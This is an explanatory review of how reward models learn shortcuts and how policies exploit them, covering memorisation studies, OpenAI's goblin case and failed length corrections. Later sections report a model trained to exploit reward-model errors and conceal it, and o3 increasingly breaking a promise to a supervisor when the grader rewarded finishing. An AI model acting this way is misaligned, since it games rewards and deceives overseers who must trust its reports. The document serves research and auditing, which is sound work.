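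On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts did not change significantly. Like the experiment with pneumonia rates, this one changed the training data, so it shows more than a correlation. But reversing a label both removes a bad example and teaches the model to prefer refusals. Deleting the same 1,000 pairs would show how much of the gain came from removing the bad examples alone.

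### Counterfactual memorisation

Another way to study the data is to train many reward models and see which pairs they get right only after training on them. The counterfactual memorisation of a pair is

E[p(chosen beats rejected) | pair in training] − E[p(chosen beats rejected) | pair held out]

where p is the probability from the Bradley–Terry formula and E is the average over many training runs. If the average is 95% when the pair was in training and 40% when it was not, the score is 0.55. A pair with averages of 95% and 93% scores 0.02, but so does a pair with 32% and 30%, so researchers have to look at both averages as well as the difference.

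In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated a similar score for image classifiers by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet. The high-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and mislabelled ones. Memorising them was often useful, since removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random pictures. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later experiment with 400 language models, in which the memorised texts also tended to be unusual, such as tables or passages in capital letters.

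A shortcut that also works on held-out pairs raises both averages and leaves little difference between them, so a high score is not a direct sign of a shortcut. The tagged horse photographs would probably have had low scores, because the classifier could recognise new horses by the same tag. Examples that go against a shortcut are more likely to have high scores, because the model can get them right only by memorising them. An auditor can read those examples and look for the rule they break.

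### What the reward models memorised

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) applied this method to two preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model as a reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. They split the data by user, so each model trained on either all of a person's choices or none of them.

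The estimate for a single pair is rough because only five runs held out that pair. Its standard error can be as high as 0.22, compared with about 0.02 for the roughly 600 runs that held out each ImageNet picture. Averages over thousands of pairs are much more reliable.

To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation score from features such as length, tone, the user's background and the size of the user's preference.

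| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English only) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 58,000 | About 137,000 |
| Users | About 1,400 | About 770 |
| Who wrote the responses | 21 language models | One language model |
| Most important features | Which model wrote each response | Size of the preference |
| Next most important | Size of the preference | Traits of the user |
| Variation in memorisation explained | 39% | 33% |

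In both datasets, the reward models memorised pairs with a clear favourite more than close pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, because a model should be able to get clear cases right by applying general rules. The PRISM result may be partly due to the training loss, which included the size of each user's preference.

Length followed the pattern expected of a shortcut. The reward models tended to rank unseen pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer or more complex, and had to memorise pairs in which it was shorter. Some of the most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM had a one-word chosen response. The models also generalised easily to responses that complied with the user's request but had to memorise refusals.

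### Which model wrote the response

The reward models for PRISM favoured the styles of particular language models. On unseen pairs, they did much worse when people had rejected a response from a model that usually wrote better responses. Neural networks can easily recognise the source of a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers trained to tell which language model had written a text reached 99% accuracy for many combinations of models.

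In PRISM, some language models win more often than others, so recognising which model wrote a response helps a reward model predict which response wins in new pairs from the same collection. Similarly, the X-ray classifiers studied by Zech and colleagues learned to recognise the hospital an image came from.

But a more capable language model tends to write better responses, whereas a hospital's image style does not cause pneumonia. The reward models and the users also ranked the 21 language models in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.8. Some of the preference for particular models is therefore legitimate. The X-ray study also had stronger evidence, partly because it included a test on images from new hospitals. Verhoeven and colleagues held out users but not language models, so they could not measure how well the reward models would judge responses from an unfamiliar language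 model. They recommend that benchmarks include such a test.

Recognising which model wrote a response would help a reward model little during policy training, because all the responses it compares come from the same policy. The policy could still earn higher reward by imitating the style of a model whose responses the reward model scores highly.

### Who judged the responses

In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the responses, so the reward models could not use a response's source as a cue. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, and had to memorise these users' choices. Education level was not an input to the models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or topics discussed.

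The clearest difference was when the users had joined. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that the first wave of data collection ran from April 10 to May 5, 2025, and the second began on September 19. About 13% of users in the English data had at most a secondary education and joined in the second wave, while only about 2% had that education and joined in the first. Like the hospital, the recruitment wave is a detail of how the researchers collected the data.

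It is unclear what the reward models learned from these users' prompts and choices. Education and recruitment wave overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in this dataset. The group's choices may also have been harder to predict, which would produce high memorisation scores without any shortcut. Comparing users with the same education from both waves would help, but the first wave contains very few of them.

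### What the Shapley values can show

Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the features with Shapley values, which divide each prediction of the small neural network among the features:

prediction for a pair = average prediction + sum of the features' Shapley values

If the average is 0.20, and model identity contributes 0.15 and length contributes −0.05, the prediction is 0.30. These values can show which features the small network uses to predict memorisation, but they don't explain the reward model's decisions. The network left more than 60% of the variation in memorisation unexplained, and it may attribute one feature's effect to another, as could have happened with education and recruitment wave.

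The ranking also depends on the measure. In PRISM, model identity had the largest Shapley values, but on its own it explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, compared with 21% for the size of the preference. Model identity may matter mainly in combination with other features. Fewer runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same Shapley ranking, so the result is not limited to the smaller model. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations and say that establishing causes would take controlled edits to the reward model's internal representations.

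Verhoeven and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the two datasets, following Movva and colleagues, but struggled to reproduce the published features. Many of the features they found had almost identical descriptions. Movva and colleagues had found similar features when they changed the random seed or the embedding model, but only checked this on HH-RLHF, which Verhoeven and colleagues did not use. An auditor should probably repeat the search several times before relying on any one feature.

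### Correlations that the model does not follow

The strength of a pattern in the preference data may not predict how much it harms a reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four reward models, they counted how often people chose responses with lists or jargon. They then made counterfactual pairs with the double-rewrite method and recorded which version new raters preferred and which the reward models scored higher.

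When only one response in a training pair used a list format, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A search of the data would have ranked lists as the more serious problem. On the counterfactual pairs, however, the reward models' choices differed from the majority of raters' in only about 15% of cases for lists, but in more than half for jargon. The raters also liked lists, so the models' preference for them was mostly accurate.

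Across five features, the average correlation between a feature and the raters' choices was −0.12, while the average correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models amplified weak patterns in their training data. Part of the difference may come from the edits, which make a feature such as jargon more noticeable to raters than in ordinary responses.

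Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had one of the five features. Disagreement with the raters fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 points for vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did. Testing the reward model before correcting its data is therefore worthwhile.

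### Biases from pretraining

Some biases come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian and colleagues had found two reward models from one developer that disagreed about the greatest thing ever: the one built on Google's Gemma favoured "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested whether this difference held more generally, using ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends".

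The same difference was present in the original language models before any reward training. To find the words on which they differed most, the researchers calculated

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word. If p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the result is 0.63. A word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a larger difference in logarithms, but its result is close to zero because neither model would ever use it. "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting symbol.

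The researchers then trained reward models from both language models on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training but never closed. An audit of the preference data could not have explained this difference, because the data were identical. Movva and colleagues suggest that such biases may persist when the two responses in every pair express similar values. People's choices then contain no information about which values they prefer, so training does little to change what the model already favours.

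More data helped in some cases. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons greatly reduced the gap between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

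The training experiments used models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters and measured one-word answers. The published reward models showed the same difference with up to 27 billion parameters. It is less certain whether the difference affects the scores of longer responses. Counterfactual pairs could test this by giving the same advice in two versions, one emphasizing independence and the other relationships.

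## What policies exploit in training and in deployed systems

A reward model's shortcut can do harm without any outside change in the data, unlike a classifier's, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the shortcut rewards. The amount of harm depends partly on how often the policy already produces the rewarded feature and partly on how strongly developers optimise the policy against the reward model.

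### How selection makes a rare feature common

Best-of-N selection can make a phrase common even if the phrase raises the reward only slightly. Suppose responses without a certain phrase have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 10, the phrase adds 1 point, and one response in 100 contains it.

For most responses the extra point makes no difference, since a response that rises from 4 to 5 still loses. But a tenth of the responses with the phrase would have scored above 9 anyway, and the bonus lifts them above 10, which no ordinary response can reach. One response in 1,000 is therefore unbeatable. If the N samples include such a response, the winner has the phrase. If they don't, the winner has it about 1% of the time, as in ordinary samples. For all but very small N, this gives

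share of winners with the phrase ≈ 1 − 0.99 × 0.999ᴺ

| Responses sampled (N) | Winners with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 2.6% |
| 64 | 7.1% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 64% |

An accuracy test would barely detect this bias, because the bonus changes which of two random responses wins in only about one of every 500 comparisons. The exact figures depend on ordinary rewards never exceeding 10. Without that limit, some ordinary responses could still beat the best responses containing the phrase, and the phrase would usually spread more slowly.

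Reinforcement learning can go further than picking from a fixed set of samples. It usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for the best policy under this penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

If a phrase adds b to the reward R and is otherwise unrelated to R, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(b/β). With b = 1 and β = 0.2, a phrase that started in 1% of responses appears in 60% of them, because its odds rise from 1:99 to about 148:99. With β = 0.1, it appears in more than 99%.

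The factor π₀(y) also shows why some biases may stay harmless. If the starting policy gives a response zero probability, no bonus can raise it. The preference for triple spaces may be harmless for this reason, much like the wrong reward in the grid game.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In the best-documented case from a deployed system, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

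With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase. A second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in conversations where the user had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personality styles ChatGPT offered. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with it as without it.

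The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

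Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences in subject, but not in style. An output with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a plainer image and scoring the output again would have separated the goblin's effect from that of the surrounding style. OpenAI does not report such a test, or how large the difference in reward was. The audit is still fairly convincing, because the reward that favoured the creatures was the one for the personality in which they were most common.

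The habit spread beyond that personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training without those instructions. The habit likely spread in part through reused model outputs. Some rewarded outputs mentioned creatures, and OpenAI used outputs from this kind of training as examples for later fine-tuning, which made the words even more frequent. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

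OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Even after a faulty reward is removed, later models can learn the behavior it produced if earlier models' outputs are still in the training data.

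Unlike in most of the vision cases, detection started from the model's output. A policy puts the exploited feature into its responses, where anyone can see it. Once OpenAI's staff had a word to search for, they could count it in every response and find the reward that caused it without attribution maps. An image classifier outputs only a label, and the label "horse" gave no sign of the copyright tag, so Bach and colleagues had to notice a suspiciously good accuracy score and then compute heatmaps.

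But finding the feature that way took several months and depended on it being funny. Users are unlikely to report that answers have become slightly more confident or contain a few more invented details. And the early check included the right words only because one researcher happened to have seen them.

### A length correction that passed its audit

The goblin reward was faulty from the start. A corrected reward can also fail when a policy or a selection step uses it, even if the correction looked successful in an audit. Besides the length-penalty experiment described earlier, Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods for removing length bias from existing reward models. One is the linear probe of Fein and colleagues. The other, published in 2025, fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction from each score.

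On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the curve worked as intended when the researchers pooled the responses to all the prompts, reducing the mean absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and a correction that is right for the pool can be wrong within each prompt.

For example, suppose the reward model gives both answers to a simple question a reward of 0 and both answers to a harder question a reward of 3.

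| | Length (hundreds of words) | Original reward | Reward − 0.9 × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question, answer 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Simple question, answer 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Harder question, answer 1 | 4 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Harder question, answer 2 | 5 | 3 | −1.5 |

Across all four answers, reward rises by 0.9 points for each hundred words, although length makes no difference within either question. Subtracting 0.9 points per hundred words brings the pooled correlation between reward and length to zero, but it also makes the shorter answer to each question score higher, a bias the original reward did not have.

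To see whether this happens with real reward models, Lamparth and colleagues used a small language model to sample 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then calculated the correlation between reward and length within each set of 64. A positive correlation means that the reward model tends to score longer responses higher.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | With curve | With probe | GSM8K: original | With curve | With probe |
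|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |

On AlpacaEval, the curve left three of the four newer reward models with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of shorter responses. On GSM8K, it strengthened the bias in all four, in favour of longer responses. The curve did help the older DeBERTa model, which had the largest original bias.

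The probe did better, probably because its direction was estimated from long and short responses to the same prompt. It brought the correlation closer to zero in every model on AlpacaEval. Yet reducing the length bias did not improve AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices. Under a scoring method that adjusts for length, the responses it selected after the probe correction won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original selections.

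The practical harm from the curve was mostly small. On AlpacaEval, win rates against the original selections ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues used the same standard setting of the correction for all five models, and tuning its strength for each might have helped. The experiment is good evidence that the pooled correlation is the wrong thing to check, but not that every correction of this type will fail.

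Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Five made the policy's responses worse in at least one setting. Another 12 measurably improved the responses, but their evaluations did not report a full set of other features that might have changed. The evaluations of the remaining 13 did not measure whether the responses improved.

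A reward model's benchmark accuracy only partly predicts how a policy optimised against it will behave. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

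### Which audited biases turn up in policies

Audits have found many more biases in reward models than researchers have traced into policies.

| Feature | Evidence from the reward | Evidence from trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Many reward models score longer responses higher | Policies grew longer in several studies |
| Creature words | One reward favoured them in 76.2% of datasets | Spread through several OpenAI models |
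| Stated confidence | Reward models score hedged answers lower | Rose in one experiment, but only under a length penalty |
| Agreement with the user | Reward models often favour the user's wrong suggestion | Mixed |
| Invented details, triple spaces | Raised the reward in rewriting tests | No published test |

Length is the feature with the strongest evidence that policies exploit it. Lamparth and colleagues list studies in which policies trained on human preferences wrote longer responses than the models they started from, and in some cases longer than the training data. This may happen less with newer reward models, some of which penalise length. In the researchers' own experiment, training against a recent Skywork reward model without a length penalty raised the average response only from 192 to 204 tokens, but they had capped responses at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth.

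The results for agreement are harder to interpret. The same experiment measured how often the policy gave up a correct answer after the user questioned it. The rate was 65% before training and between 58% and 65% afterwards, and the length penalty had no significant effect. The starting rate was already high, which may have left training little room to raise it. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy trained to exploit either wordiness or agreement also showed more of the other, so the two may share a representation in the reward model.

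The most obvious gap is evidence on whether policies exploit the biases that Wang and colleagues found by automated search. Lamparth and colleagues trained their policy against the reward model that Wang and colleagues had audited, but measured length, accuracy, confidence and agreement. Nobody has published a count of invented quotations or triple spaces in the output of a policy trained this way. Triple spaces would be easy to count, but invented quotations would take more work because someone has to check them against the facts.

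Policies can also exploit an LLM judge that works from a checklist. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which a weak judge checked responses against written criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. For example, the policy gained credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion or for mentioning roughly the right topic.

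A more alarming claim is that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead the people who judge them. One paper reported that trained models defended wrong answers with evidence that was more convincing but fabricated or selective. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, criticises that paper's experimental design and reports a failed attempt to reproduce its results in the one setting tested. This does not refute the claim for the other settings, but the claim should not count as an established case of exploitation.

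### A planted flaw and four blind teams

OpenAI traced a strange habit, the use of creature words, back to the reward that caused it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this when the model has been trained to hide the cause, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their experiment resembles the vision tests with planted shortcuts, except that they planted the flaw in a policy.

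Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor. They then continued the training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, on artificial documents that described these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using a simulated reward that had these errors, and trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

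The training never rewarded the model for exploiting the other five errors, which served as a test, but the model began to exploit them anyway. It also exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to other entities, such as mathematicians. Models that had the same reward training without the artificial documents showed much less of this behaviour. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models favour, not just 47 separate habits.

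Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How the team found the cause | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
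| 3 | Weights and data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1's only researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which autoencoder features activated. One of them also activated on the artificial documents, which led the researcher directly to the list of errors. Team 2 first catalogued the model's odd behaviours, then entered a list of them and found a similar feature.

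Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answer, as if the model were privately planning what not to mention, and let it continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for. The team had already found the documents slightly earlier, because the set-up accidentally used the same fictional name in the documents and in another part of the training data. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's exploitative behaviours.

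Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. Team 3 had the weights but did not use them, so it differed from Team 4 mainly in its access to the data. Marks and colleagues later ran an ordinary search by meaning, using Team 1's sentence and a small separate language model but not the audited model. The search ranked one of the artificial documents 20th out of 4.5 million text sequences.

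The autoencoders did better in follow-up tests where the researchers entered an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate. Autoencoder features still led to the documents, while the search by meaning usually failed. Starting from an example is closer to the situation of an auditor who has a strange response and no theory about it, but the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests.

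The game was easier than a real audit because the training data contained an explicit list of the errors. OpenAI's staff had no document stating that a reward favoured goblins. The teams also examined no clean models, so the game cannot show how often they would have reported a hidden cause that did not exist. Such mistakes are plausible, since some auditors spent time looking for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model tended to insert.

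The teams audited a policy and could not examine the simulated reward, so the result provides little evidence about how well the same tools would work on a reward model. It does suggest that developers should keep the training data and the policy's outputs available to whoever audits the reward. Anthropic has since repeated the training procedure with the same number of errors on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to create a benchmark for new auditing methods.

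### Policies that reason about their grader

Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to follow what it had read about reward models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a related tendency can develop in ordinary reinforcement learning. They call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the preferences of its grader, the program that scores its outputs. They compare such a policy to the X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital, since both can give the right output for the wrong reason.

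A policy that follows the grader is hard to identify from its behaviour, because it acts the same way as one that follows the developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Stating a new preference in the prompt may not distinguish the two, because the model may recognise the test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

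The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned before testing it. They trained two copies of the same model on artificial documents with opposite content. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. For a feature f, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

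where the other party always prefers what the grader does not. Without this conflict, a model might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In the most serious test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task.

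| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour also grew during training, though the trend varied between tests. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the model simply became more responsive to any stated preference.

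The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Other researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three more models, each trained to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it was trained to please.

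An audit of the reward model could miss reward-seeking entirely. Rewriting tests, probes and clustering are all ways to find response attributes that earn too much reward. A reward-seeking policy need not rely on any fixed attribute, and the reward model may have scored every training response correctly. The fault appears only when the policy has a different grader or no grader. Fixing a known bias in the reward model would not remove the tendency either, and might only change what the policy learns about the grader.

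Other evidence concerns whether models are aware of the grader, which is different from acting on that awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measures how often Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from every stage of training, writes that it is being tested. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during training on preference pairs, and rose again during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. The increase fits the trend in o3, but the fall during preference training suggests that awareness does not rise steadily throughout training. These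 measurements also do not show whether Olmo 3 would change its behaviour to suit a grader, which would require an experiment like the one on o3.
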